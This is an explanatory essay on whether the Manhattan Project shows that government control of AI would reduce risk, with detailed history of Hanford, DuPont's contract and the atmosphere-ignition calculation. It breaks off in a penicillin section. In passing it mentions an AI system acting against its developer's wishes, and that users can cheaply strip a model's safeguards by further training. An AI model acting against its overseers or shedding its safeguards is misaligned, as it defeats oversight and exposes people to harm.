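# The Manhattan Project analogy for AI: does government control of dangerous technologies reduce risk?

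## What is being compared, and what the comparison can show

The Manhattan Project was the secret programme, funded by the federal government and run by the Army, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) of the 2020s comes instead from companies that compete for customers and investors, and this difference is central to a long debate about government control of AI. Analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and some fifty other things, but the nuclear comparison has prevailed, according to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Some who use it want governments to take charge. A US commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to Congress in 2024, and Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction that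 should not stay in private hands. Others read the same history as a warning against government control, or think it has little to do with AI.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026) doubts the analogy in *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*. He sees the wartime project as the model case of state-led industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms in decades when research money was moving from the public sector to the private. But private interests also played a part in nuclear weapons. A Brookings Institution study that Tooze cites put American spending on the nuclear arms race at about $5.5 trillion between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and a large part of that went to contractors who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed. The two cases differ in who decided that the work should happen and who could stop it.

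In late 2026, a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. Industry makes over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and almost all the computing power behind them comes from chips made by one foundry in Taiwan. Quartz, reporting on the same index, counts 50 notable American releases in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones. It also cites an estimate that Chinese government funds have put $184 billion into AI firms since 2000, so the industry is less purely private in China than in America. *Astronomical AI Investment* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean report based on company filings, says that OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure by 2030, and that Google's parent, Alphabet, plans up to $205 billion of capital investment in 2026. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord,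 2022) estimates that the entire American bomb programme cost about $30 billion in 2016 prices.

### Forms of government control

"Government control" can range from required paperwork for exporting a machine to soldiers guarding a laboratory. The table lists the main types of control, from lightest to strictest.

| Form of control | What the government does | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy rules and export limits | Leaves development to others, but restricts who may learn or buy certain things | Restricted data, the US category that makes certain nuclear information secret whoever produces it |
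| Licensing | Lets private firms develop the technology if a regulator approves and inspects them | US nuclear power stations |
| Contracting | Pays private firms to build or run something for it | Weapons plants that the government owns and a company runs for a fee |
| Centralised project | Puts all of a country's or alliance's most advanced work into one organisation | The Manhattan Project |
| State monopoly | Forbids anyone else by law to own or develop the technology | Bomb material in the United States after 1946 |
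| International ownership | Hands the dangerous parts to a body above all governments | The Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected |

Governments combine these forms of control. The Manhattan Project was a centralised project that also relied on secrecy and contracting. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes it as a collaboration between the military, the civilian government, industrial contractors and academic scientists. Nationalisation, in which the government takes ownership of companies or their key assets, is one way to move from lighter forms of control to heavier ones.

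American AI is still under the lighter forms of government control. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips and buys AI from companies under contract, and its 2026 dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms. As Siegler (2026) recounts in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the White House was planning in August 2026 to vet frontier models before their wide release, and several AI leaders had endorsed a standards body to test them, an idea from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Both plans lean towards licensing, and neither would give the government ownership of anything. Poneman (2024) had already concluded in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that it was too late for governments to monopolise AI, because the main actors, the investment and the intellectual property were private.

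### Four outcomes

Whether any of these arrangements "reduced risk" depends on which risk one has in mind. Arguments about AI tend to run four together.

Accident risk is the chance of unintended harm from developing or running a technology, such as a reactor fire or an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous technology, or of the knowledge to make it, to more states or groups. A race is a contest in which rivals hurry because each expects to lose something important by finishing second. That expectation is enough to start a race, even without a serious rival. Americans started work on the bomb because they feared a German one, but Wellerstein points out that Germany explored the question without ever committing the resources for a real production programme. Abuse of power covers what the holder of a technology may do with it when nobody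 can effectively object.

A measure can reduce one of these risks while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. The men who ran the Manhattan Project deliberately kept information from Congress, and fewer than a dozen people settled wartime policy on the bomb, yet Soviet spies still infiltrated the project. Secrecy therefore greatly weakened accountability and did little to prevent proliferation to the rival that mattered most after the war. By contrast, *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points to permissive action links, which are coded locks on warheads, and to American willingness to share the technology with Moscow. Better locks make an unauthorised launch less likely but don't change the number of warheads.

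Advocates of a government takeover overlook abuse of power more often than any other outcome. Gibbons compares an American president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, with the head of an AI company, who can decide more or less alone to release a model that may later cause large-scale harm. Moving AI from the company to the state would change who makes the decision, but would not by itself require a second person to agree to it.

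### The nuclear basics

In fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium, which releases energy and more neutrons. If each split causes more than one further split on average, the result is a chain reaction that grows exponentially. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. Ord writes that three physicists independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of the news getting out.

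Getting the material for an atomic bomb was far harder than having the idea. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only 0.7% of it is the lighter isotope uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically identical, so bomb-makers have to separate them by a tiny difference in mass. This process, called enrichment, took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. The wartime plants mainly did it by pushing uranium gas through barriers or sorting atoms with electromagnets. Wartime engineers did not succeed with gas centrifuges, which spin the gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards and which later turned out to be about fifty times more efficient. Once there is enough highly enriched uranium, the bomb itself is fairly simple, with a gun barrel that fires one piece of uranium into another.

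The second route to a bomb uses a reactor, which keeps a chain reaction steady. The reactor can run on natural uranium if very pure graphite or heavy water slows the neutrons down. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it, which makes the material cheaper to produce. The American uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs. But plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that starts the chain reaction too early for a gun design to work. The designers had to crush a ball of plutonium inwards with precisely shaped explosives, a technique so difficult that Ord doubts they would have managed it in time without three particular experts.

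Most nuclear power reactors run on slightly enriched uranium. A plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it further for bombs, so inspectors are needed to check that civilian plants aren't used to make weapons material.

Ord divides the Manhattan Project's work into "insight", sudden progress by gifted people, and "grind", steady progress that money and labour can buy. All the scientific work made up only 8% of the project's cost, while about two thirds went on construction. Making the bomb was mostly a huge building job, so governments that later wanted to stop others from repeating it had large structures to look for.

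### Where AI differs

The most obvious difference between the Manhattan Project and AI development is that the US government is neither the sole nor the main builder of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable at which several participants complained that talk of a new Manhattan Project obscures this fact, which means the government cannot rely on centralised secrecy or direct state control. That is true in 2026, but it is the least useful difference in this argument, because people who want nationalisation already know it and propose to change it.

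Differences in the technology itself matter more, because no change of ownership would remove them. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment begins his essay for the same roundtable with the point that the bomb had no essential secret that anyone could have kept for long. Outsiders could, however, control the material. Inspectors know from physics roughly how much enriched uranium or plutonium is worrying. Nobody can give an equivalent figure for computing power, since data, training methods and system design also matter.

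AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further and argues that AI has no input from which a government could reliably exclude others. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them to China in quantity, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. Klyman and Piliero are otherwise sceptical of the analogy but consider AI's dependence on chips its one important strength. Their view is more convincing for now, because nearly all the hardware comes through a single foundry. The AI Frontiers article also makes the nuclear case look simpler than it was. Ord records that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, but that this could never have lasted because low-grade ore is plentiful. The barrier was the industrial plant that turned ore into bomb material,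 and a chip foundry is a similar barrier for as long as rivals cannot build one.

The ease of copying AI models has no nuclear parallel. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts the rare materials and complex infrastructure that fission needs with how cheaply models spread once somebody releases the weights. Klyman and Piliero add that users can quickly and cheaply remove a model's safeguards with a little more training. Controls on chips can therefore limit who makes a frontier model, but they do little to limit who runs one that has already leaked.

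AI is also a general-purpose technology. The system that helps a chemist find a drug could help someone else make a nerve agent, and there is no separate military step for an inspector to identify, as there is with enrichment to bomb grade. The AI Frontiers article adds that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one transforms its strategic position, whereas better AI brings advantage by degrees. The article allows one exception, a superintelligence that gave its maker a lasting lead. Many who call for a crash programme believe in that exception, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them.

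Some older objections to the analogy are out of date. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written by Martin and Halina around 2019, argued that only a wealthy state, and probably only one at war, could spend on that scale on a single technical project. Several companies now do so. The paper's point that AI lacks a clear goal holds up better. Everyone on the Manhattan Project knew after the first test in July 1945 that they had built what they set out to build, but researchers still do not agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all mental work. A state project or treaty aimed at AGI has the same problem.

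The answer may depend on the kind of AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the RAND Corporation, argues that nuclear-style international governance may suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, Vermeer suggests the rules on genetic engineering as a model instead. On this view, the analogy could fit the training of the largest models but not the copies that circulate a year later.

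### Hatz's review of the research

The fullest survey of this literature is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by the political scientist Sophia Hatz. Hatz ran keyword searches in two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web, then followed up the reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain for lessons. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations or that discussed the analogy without working through a nuclear case or theory, which left 43.

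The papers fall into four areas. The first covers the early years, from the discovery of fission to the first plans for control. It is divided over secrecy, which may have gained some time but did not prevent leaks, and which damaged deliberation and trust. The second covers strategy between rival powers. It includes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety work can raise the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. The third and largest covers international institutions, above all whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. Most of these papers stress that the agency's model would transfer poorly to AI. The fourth covers domestic safety regulation. It is the newest and most optimistic, and borrows from the rules for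 nuclear power, aviation and medicines.

Hatz finds that these works describe both technologies as potentially transformative and strategically important, with civil and military uses, origins in scientific breakthroughs and the potential for large-scale harm. Besides the differences already described, the authors mention that AI is progressing quickly, that it is difficult to verify what a rival is doing with software, and that there is no agreement on the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

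Hatz mainly argues that these differences weaken the analogy less than critics suppose, because researchers mostly use it in ways that do not require a close likeness. They adapt concepts from it, such as deterrence. They also use it to identify policies that worked for uranium but would fail for software. Finally, they use it to widen the range of plans that people will discuss, since serious statesmen once considered giving an international body a monopoly over all dangerous nuclear activity.

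This is a convincing account of how scholars use the analogy, but a weaker defence of it, because the selection rules favoured authors who had found nuclear history useful. The three uses also differ in what they can support. Borrowed concepts and bolder imaginations help people think of options, but give no reason to expect that an option will work. The warnings make claims about cause and effect, so supporting them requires knowing why a policy succeeded or failed in the nuclear case.

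### What a few cases can support

It is hard to know whether government control made the bomb less dangerous than private control would have. Historians cannot rerun the 1940s with the bomb in private hands, and Hatz reports a complaint by Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan, that there is only one case to study and the record may be biased. Ord is a little more hopeful, because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb, which makes it something of a natural experiment. Comparing the five programmes can help answer questions about scientific obstacles or managerial competence, but not about ownership, because all five belonged to governments. No company tried to build a bomb on its own account, so nobody can say whether one would have been more careless, slower, or more willing to stop.

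The war makes the Manhattan Project an even more unusual case. The project cost as much as nine days of American war spending, which helps to explain how it could overrun its budget so freely. The flight of scientists from Hitler had left an exceptional share of the world's physicists in one country, and fear of a Nazi bomb kept them working under rules that few would have accepted in peacetime. A government that took over AI laboratories now would perhaps have the legal powers, but it would lack the wartime mood that made people accept such rules.

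Nearly every historical case in this debate is also hard to interpret because governments impose strict control on the technologies they already think most dangerous. Comparing state-run and private technologies without accounting for this is like concluding that intensive care kills people because its patients die more often than those on ordinary wards. The bias can run in either direction. Plutonium is toxic and radioactive whoever handles it, so a count of accidents will tend to make state ownership look worse than it is. But plutonium is also very hard to produce, which itself limits how many countries have the bomb, so counting those countries will tend to overstate how well state control works.

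Comparisons are more informative when they hold the technology fixed, as when they look at one kind of plant before and after a change of owner or regulator, or the same type of machine under two governments at the same time. Such cases exist, but something else usually changed in the same years.

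## The Manhattan Project: a government programme built by private companies

The American government was in charge of atomic bomb research for almost six years but made slow progress in the first three. In October 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt responded to a letter from Albert Einstein about the danger of a German bomb by setting up a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee recommended limited funding for research on enrichment and chain reactions (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 1999). Ord puts American spending up to September 1942 at only $15 million. Over the next three years the government spent more than a hundred times as much.

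Lack of money was only part of the trouble. British scientists were ahead on the theory, and in 1941 they sent Briggs their main findings, known as the MAUD report. Briggs filed the report away without showing it to the American scientists, who had spent two years thinking about a type of uranium bomb that would have fizzled. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence what the report contained, and the two pressed Washington to act. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help.

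In Ord's account, the turning point came in September 1942, when Leslie Groves, an Army general, took over the project and the government gave it the highest priority rating. One of the first results was the purchase of about 1,250 tonnes of rich Congolese uranium ore that Edgar Sengier, a Belgian mining executive, had stored on Staten Island. Sengier had told officials about the ore in the spring, but for months nobody answered his letters. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014), one of Groves's officers met Sengier the day after Groves took charge and bought all of it. The priority rating also let the project take resources from other war work. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, recalled that the only machine long enough to make the reactor's aluminium tubes was being used to make wing spars for bombers, until a federal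 directive stopped spar production.

The change was less sudden than it appears from the spending figures, since intensive plutonium research had begun in December 1941 and the Army had taken charge of it in June 1942. But the government controlled the work both when it was slow and when it was fast, so government control alone cannot explain the speed. In 1942 the programme gained money, first claim on scarce materials and a manager who made decisions quickly.

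### Where the money and the people went

In 1944, its peak year, the project took about 0.4% of American GDP. Its whole cost came to about 0.75% of one year's GDP. In June 1944 its contractors employed a little over 125,000 people, about one in five hundred working Americans. The military personnel, whom Ord counts separately, numbered several thousand. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so around half a million worked on the project at one time or another.

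The table gives Ord's breakdown of the cost, with the main companies at the big plants.

| Site or activity | Purpose | Main companies | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enrichment by gaseous diffusion | Kellex (design), Union Carbide (operation) | 26% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic enrichment | Stone & Webster (construction), Tennessee Eastman (operation) | 24% |
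| Rest of Oak Ridge | Thermal diffusion plant, pilot reactor and other facilities | DuPont (pilot reactor) | 10% |
| Hanford, Washington state | Plutonium production | DuPont (design, construction and operation) | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Bomb design | | 4% |
| Other research and development | | | 4% |
| Special materials and heavy water | | | 6% |
| Air Force | Bombers and training | | 4% |
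| Government overhead | | | 2% |

Half the project's money went to two enrichment plants, while 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory under Robert Oppenheimer that most people picture when they think of the project.

The big factories were contractor-operated plants, which the government owned and private companies designed or ran for a fee. Few of the companies had asked for the work. Most already had important war contracts, and some thought the task impossible. In an early agreement quoted by the Y-12 National Security Complex (2012), Stone & Webster was to receive a fixed fee of $2.9 million for building a plant, less than 1% of its estimated cost of $346 million. Because the fee was fixed, the company gained nothing by running up costs or by economising on safety.

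### One command, several methods

Groves could decide what happened at every site, but nobody knew in 1942 which method would produce enough bomb material in time. The project therefore built plants for several methods at once and developed both a uranium and a plutonium bomb. It even used three parallel production lines to convert uranium ore into metal.

Kellex, a company that the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg had set up to build K-25, finished a third of the plant before it had a suitable barrier, the part on which the whole plant depended. K-25 used gaseous diffusion, which works because the lighter uranium atoms in a gas pass through a porous barrier slightly faster than the heavier ones. The difference is so small that the gas has to go through thousands of barriers in turn. While Kellex was building the plant, Groves ordered a factory in Illinois to mass-produce a promising barrier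 design from Columbia University. When Kellex came up with a better design late in 1943, Groves agreed to strip and refit the factory.

Late in the war the engineers also realised that each enrichment method worked best at a different stage, and linked the plants so that one fed the next. Thermal diffusion could not produce bomb-grade uranium but was efficient as a first step. Several teams had tried different solutions, as rivals in a market would, but the government owned all the plants and could combine the results. Independent firms competing for a single prize would have had good reason to keep their methods to themselves.

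This was an expensive way to work. Ord explains that it was possible because the budget was loose and enrichment mostly needed construction workers and operators, which left the scarce scientists free for the plutonium bomb. The two bombs were ready within three days of each other, although they posed different problems. The main mistake was giving up on the centrifuge too early. A government with less money or more time would probably have chosen one or two methods and accepted a higher chance of failure.

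### DuPont's terms

DuPont, a chemical and explosives company, had the hardest industrial job. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, was developing a way to make plutonium in reactors, then called piles. Groves wanted DuPont to turn this research into full-sized factories. Unusually, the company designed, built and ran its own plants, which also made secrets easier to keep.

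DuPont did not want the job. In November 1942 its engineers spent a few days in Chicago and found no fatal obstacle, but the company told Groves that the odds of regular production in 1945 were poor even on favourable assumptions. It also suggested that the government compare plutonium with the two rival enrichment processes before committing itself. The government set up a committee of five to do this, borrowed three of its members from DuPont, and gave it less than a week. Johnston (2011), in *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible*, found that DuPont's team had more short-term confidence in electromagnetic enrichment than in plutonium. If a plutonium reactor had to be built, they preferred one that used heavy water, but far too little was available. The government asked DuPont again, and the company accepted in December.

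The government would pay all of DuPont's costs plus a fee of one dollar, own any patents, and cover the company against losses and liabilities, according to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a history by the US Department of Energy. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War, and its managers wanted to avoid the charge again. They also promised to leave the atomic business after the war, and did so in 1946 despite a plea from the Secretary of War. In return, they insisted on complete control of the plutonium work. Groves and Compton were happy to agree, because it saved them from having to coordinate a university and a manufacturer.

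The government's acceptance of liability mattered a great deal, as the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* shows. In it, the government, the university and DuPont recorded what they were about to attempt. Researchers had so far made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, and the plant was meant to produce roughly a pound a day. Each reactor would be a graphite block with about 1,500 aluminium tubes running through it, holding uranium and cooled by river water. If as few as fifteen of the most critical tubes failed, the reactor might never run again, because radiation would keep repair crews away for months.

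The parties also described how a reactor could kill people. If the cooling water stopped for a few seconds and the control rods failed to go in, the remaining water would start to boil within three seconds. Water absorbs neutrons, so its loss would speed up the chain reaction and produce more heat. The reactor might burst, and its uranium might burn into a cloud of radioactive smoke that would kill or injure people until the wind had diluted it. Early measurements suggested that rising temperature would slow the reaction in time, but nobody was certain. The three parties agreed that "no precautions will guarantee safety". DuPont would use its best judgement, and the government would be responsible for the results.

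### The arguments over place and pace

Compton had planned to put both the experimental reactor and the chemical separation plant on the university campus. In the autumn of 1942, according to Atomic Archive's *DuPont Joins the Team*, the committee overseeing the research agreed it would be safer to build the reactor in the Argonne forest outside Chicago and the pilot plant in Tennessee. Enrico Fermi nevertheless achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction at the university, in the middle of a large city, on 2 December.

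The quarrel over where to put the reactors continued after DuPont joined. Johnston draws on the diary of Crawford Greenewalt, the company's technical director for the project, who wanted Fermi's reactor off the campus and the much more powerful pilot reactor well away from Chicago. The Princeton physicist John Wheeler, then on Compton's staff, had calculated that if the control rods were fully out, the uranium could vaporise and leave lethal radioactivity over a radius of five miles. The Army could not have evacuated an area that size in northern Illinois. Greenewalt got his way with support from Groves and Compton, but the group that had expected to build the pilot reactor at Argonne threatened to resign.

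The Tennessee site was also too close to a city, Knoxville, for the full-scale reactors, so the project chose Hanford, a remote stretch of the Columbia River. Site rules allowed no town of more than 1,000 people within twenty miles of the operating area. The planners also placed the reactors six or seven miles apart, so that an accident at one would be less likely to disable the others. DuPont deserves only part of the credit for these precautions, because Compton's scientists had asked for a site of about 225 square miles with towns and railways kept at a distance, and a physicist had calculated what an accident might do.

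The two sides differed more sharply over the design of the reactors. The Chicago physicists had planned to run their pilot reactor for about a month, let it cool, and then take it apart by remote control with a circular saw and a crane to get at the uranium. They would rotate the operators to limit each person's radiation dose. DuPont's engineers thought this naive. They also doubted that anyone could build the laboratory's first design for a production reactor, let alone run it.

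The physicists thought DuPont was wasting time. Eugene Wigner, who led the design of the water-cooled reactor, saw Hanford as a quick and dirty way to make plutonium and considered the company needlessly slow. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, by his former assistant Weinberg (2004), confirms this. Wigner and his colleague Leo Szilard threatened to resign. They were refugees from Europe who had been warning Washington about a German bomb since 1939, and they thought DuPont's careful engineering was giving Hitler more time.

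The DuPont chemist Dale Babcock remembered much less trouble. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*, he attributed most of the criticism to young men who had just got their doctorates. Greenewalt's diary is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, and it records the resignation threats. But the two organisations learned to work together. The university had to agree to every major technical decision before DuPont acted on it, and experienced Chicago scientists later moved to Tennessee and Hanford to help run the reactors.

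### The extra fuel channels

DuPont and the Army built the first Hanford reactor in eleven months, from October 1943 to September 1944, according to Gerber (1995). The reactor started up as planned, ran for a few hours, and then began to shut down. It recovered when the operators left it alone, then shut down again.

The cause was xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons so strongly that it can stop the chain reaction. When uranium splits, some of the fragments are radioactive iodine, which decays into xenon-135 over several hours. Once the reactor stops, the xenon gradually decays and the reaction can begin again. Wheeler, who by then was working with DuPont, identified the xenon from the timing of the shutdowns, which suggested that one substance was decaying into another that absorbed neutrons.

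The three parties had listed poisoning in 1943 as one way the plant might fail, and Wheeler had tried to work out how bad it could be. Physicists measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons in units called barns. Babcock recalled that the highest value then known was about 50,000 barns, and that Wheeler had calculated that the reactor could tolerate a fission product of up to about 150,000. The value for xenon-135 was about 3.5 million.

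The reactor could keep running because it had 2,004 fuel channels instead of the 1,500 in Wigner's design. The operators loaded uranium into the spare channels until the extra neutrons offset the effect of the xenon. Bankoff, who took part in the start-up, recalled that the power held steady once around 1,950 channels were loaded. Without the spare channels the reactor would have been useless, or at best far less productive, and its thick shielding would have made it very hard to enlarge.

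This became a favourite story about prudent engineers and overconfident scientists. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room* recounts a poem DuPont's staff had about George Graves, Greenewalt's deputy, in which he demands a bigger reactor because "the longhairs may have missed". Atomic Archive's *Xenon Poisoning* also credits the foresight of DuPont's engineers and mentions scientists who had complained of excessive caution.

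The people involved gave different accounts of the extra tubes. Bankoff credited Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design work, who had followed normal chemical engineering practice and ordered a margin of one third. Graves said there was "some mythology" about the tubes. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *George Graves's Interview*, he explained that the Chicago scientists had asked for a late design change that added tubes, and that he and Greenewalt had insisted on keeping a 10% safety margin on top of that. Babcock remembered that, just as the shield blocks were ready to ship, he and Graves went to warn the manufacturing director that the smaller reactor would probably not reach full power.

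Weinberg's explanation is more favourable to Wigner. When Compton gave Wigner the job in the spring of 1942, uranium was very scarce, and Compton told him to manage with 200 tons, which was enough for 1,500 channels. Weinberg wrote that much more uranium was available by the time DuPont arrived. He had also heard that Fermi was the first to suggest a larger reactor, and that Graves then decided on it, although it exceeded Compton's limit by about 50 tons.

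Weinberg is probably right that the lean design began as a response to scarcity, but his dates are doubtful. In September 1943, nine months after DuPont joined, the three parties were still planning for 1,500 channels and 200 tons per reactor, and still gave the uranium shortage as a reason to build few reactors. According to all the accounts, DuPont made the final decision to pay for a margin. It seems to have done so partly because physicists, some of them by then on its own team, had told it what might go wrong.

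### What happened to caution without profit or rivals

DuPont had no profit to make at Hanford, no competitor for the work and no liability if it went wrong. People who distrust private AI companies might expect a firm to be more careful without profit or competition, but an economist would expect it to be less careful without liability, since someone else would pay for its mistakes. DuPont was careful, but it is hard to attribute this to the contract.

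DuPont was already cautious when it joined the project. Bankoff called the one-third margin normal practice in chemical engineering, and DuPont had learned that practice as a commercial explosives maker. It also had a reputation to protect. But the contract did remove a reason to skimp, because all three parties had agreed that cost came second to speed, reliable production and safety. A firm that had to pay for the extra 50 tons of uranium itself might have decided to do without it.

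The people who most wanted to speed up the project had no commercial motive. Wigner and Szilard were academics who wanted the bomb sooner because they feared losing the race to build it, and removing profit from the project did not reduce that fear.

The government's hurry also made DuPont less cautious than it would otherwise have been. DuPont stated on the record that it would normally have moved from the laboratory to full production through more and longer stages. Instead it had to design the Hanford reactors at the same time as the pilot plant, so it could not learn much from the pilot. The pilot reactor was cooled by air, while Hanford used water, and its maximum capacity was 0.4% of one large unit's. The parties also agreed that extreme secrecy had harmed the speed, quality and reliability of the work. Draughtsmen and construction workers did not know what they were building, so they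 were poorly placed to notice faults.

The xenon episode is weaker evidence about accident risk than its fame suggests, because the spare channels protected plutonium output. Without them, the reactor would have stopped, which would have been expensive but safe. DuPont's stand on siting is better evidence, and so is the job Graves gave himself. He called himself a "sweeper" who looked for problems others had overlooked. He worried that river water would corrode the tubes, so he had a test rig built with real tubes and fuel and water from the Columbia. The tubes did not corrode, but the fuel rattled violently in the current, so the engineers added a third rib to each tube to hold it still.

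Even this left serious problems undiscovered. By August 1945 Worthington was warning that radiation had cut the graphite's ability to conduct heat by 30% and might be making it brittle. He could see no fix except rebuilding the reactors.

The arrangement's most useful feature may have been that two organisations with different habits had to agree. The physicists knew what a reactor might do, DuPont's engineers knew how large plants fail, and neither group worked for the other. DuPont could also have left the project, which gave its objections some weight. This check did not depend on the fee being one dollar, and a government could write the same check into a contract with a company that made a profit.

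### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

The project's most alarming safety question did not get a check of this kind. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer, Edward Teller and a few other physicists were considering whether an atomic bomb could set off a much larger explosion by fusion. Fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, needs enormous heat. Teller noticed that an atomic bomb would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth, and wondered whether they might start fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea. A self-sustaining reaction would spread around the world.

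Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that it could not happen. Teller's first estimate had looked frightening because it used such pessimistic assumptions.

The argument rests on a balance of energy. A patch of burning air can ignite the air around it only if fusion releases energy faster than the patch loses it:

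energy gained from fusion per second > energy lost as radiation per second

Nitrogen nuclei seldom get close enough to fuse because their strong positive charges repel each other. The electrons in the hot gas also give off radiation, and because air is transparent, most of that energy escapes instead of heating the surrounding air. Three of the project's scientists wrote up the calculation in 1946, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the energy losses exceed the gains at any temperature.

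They reached this conclusion using assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide with enough energy, and that each reaction releases the most energy that any possible reaction could. Under these assumptions, the margin of safety shrank as the temperature rose. But to make the air that hot across a large enough volume, a ball more than a hundred metres wide, a bomb would have had to split over a thousand tonnes of fissile material, and the bombs of 1945 contained only kilograms. In an even larger fireball, the radiation would carry off energy faster still as it collided with hot electrons on its way out.

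The physicists were right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they ended their 1946 paper by admitting that the argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory, and they called for more work. By then the United States had exploded five bombs. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, watched the first test in July 1945 and was so stunned by the length of the flash that he thought for an instant the atmosphere had caught fire.

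Ord objects to how the scientists checked their answer. Wartime secrecy ruled out any review by outsiders, so a calculation on which the whole world depended received less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The scientists who did the calculation were also building the bomb and wanted it to work, so they were badly placed to judge whether to stop. Ord also doubts that a handful of scientists, or even a single country, had the right to decide for everyone else that the risk was small enough. He argues for humility by pointing to a later American bomb test, in which weapons scientists with more time and knowledge got the explosive yield wrong by a factor of three.

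That comparison is a little harsh. The later scientists were trying to predict one number accurately and left out a reaction that mattered. The ignition calculation only had to show that the bomb would stay within a safe limit, and it left a wide margin. But a margin protects only against errors in the quantities the calculation includes, and a missing reaction is the kind of error an outsider might have spotted.

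A private company could also have hidden such a calculation, as a trade secret. But a company would have had more difficulty stopping physicists elsewhere from publishing their own, whereas the wartime government employed most of the relevant experts and bound them to secrecy. Ord suggests two remedies that would have been possible despite that secrecy: a "red team" ordered to make the best case against going ahead, and a second group of physicists to work through the problem separately. Either would have added very little to the cost of a project that was already funding three ways to enrich uranium.

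## Penicillin, synthetic rubber and the polio vaccine: competing firms under government direction

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush, ran the early bomb research along with dozens of other programmes, most of them organised differently. It finished handing its fission work to the Army in May 1943 but carried on with radar, rockets, military medicine and much else. It spent $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts and left the research itself to universities and companies. Gross and Sampat (2022) argue in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who call for a new Manhattan Project often have the wrong precedent in mind, and that OSRD as a whole is sometimes a better one.

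OSRD's first standard contract let the government decide who would own any invention, and several firms refused to sign it. They would be lending their best people at cost, often to work on problems close to their own business, and the government might then license the results to their competitors and not to them. After long negotiations, OSRD offered a second contract, under which the firm could patent what it invented and the government got a free licence for military use. OSRD kept the stricter first contract for medical research and for laboratories it had largely paid for, and moved the fission contractors onto it once a bomb looked possible.

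### How penicillin grew

Howard Florey and Norman Heatley of Oxford University brought penicillin to the United States in the summer of 1941, looking for someone to make it in quantity. Alexander Fleming had noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and the Oxford team had turned the mould's product into a drug, but they could barely make enough for one person. An early patient, a policeman with a badly infected scratch, improved for some days and then died because the supply ran out.

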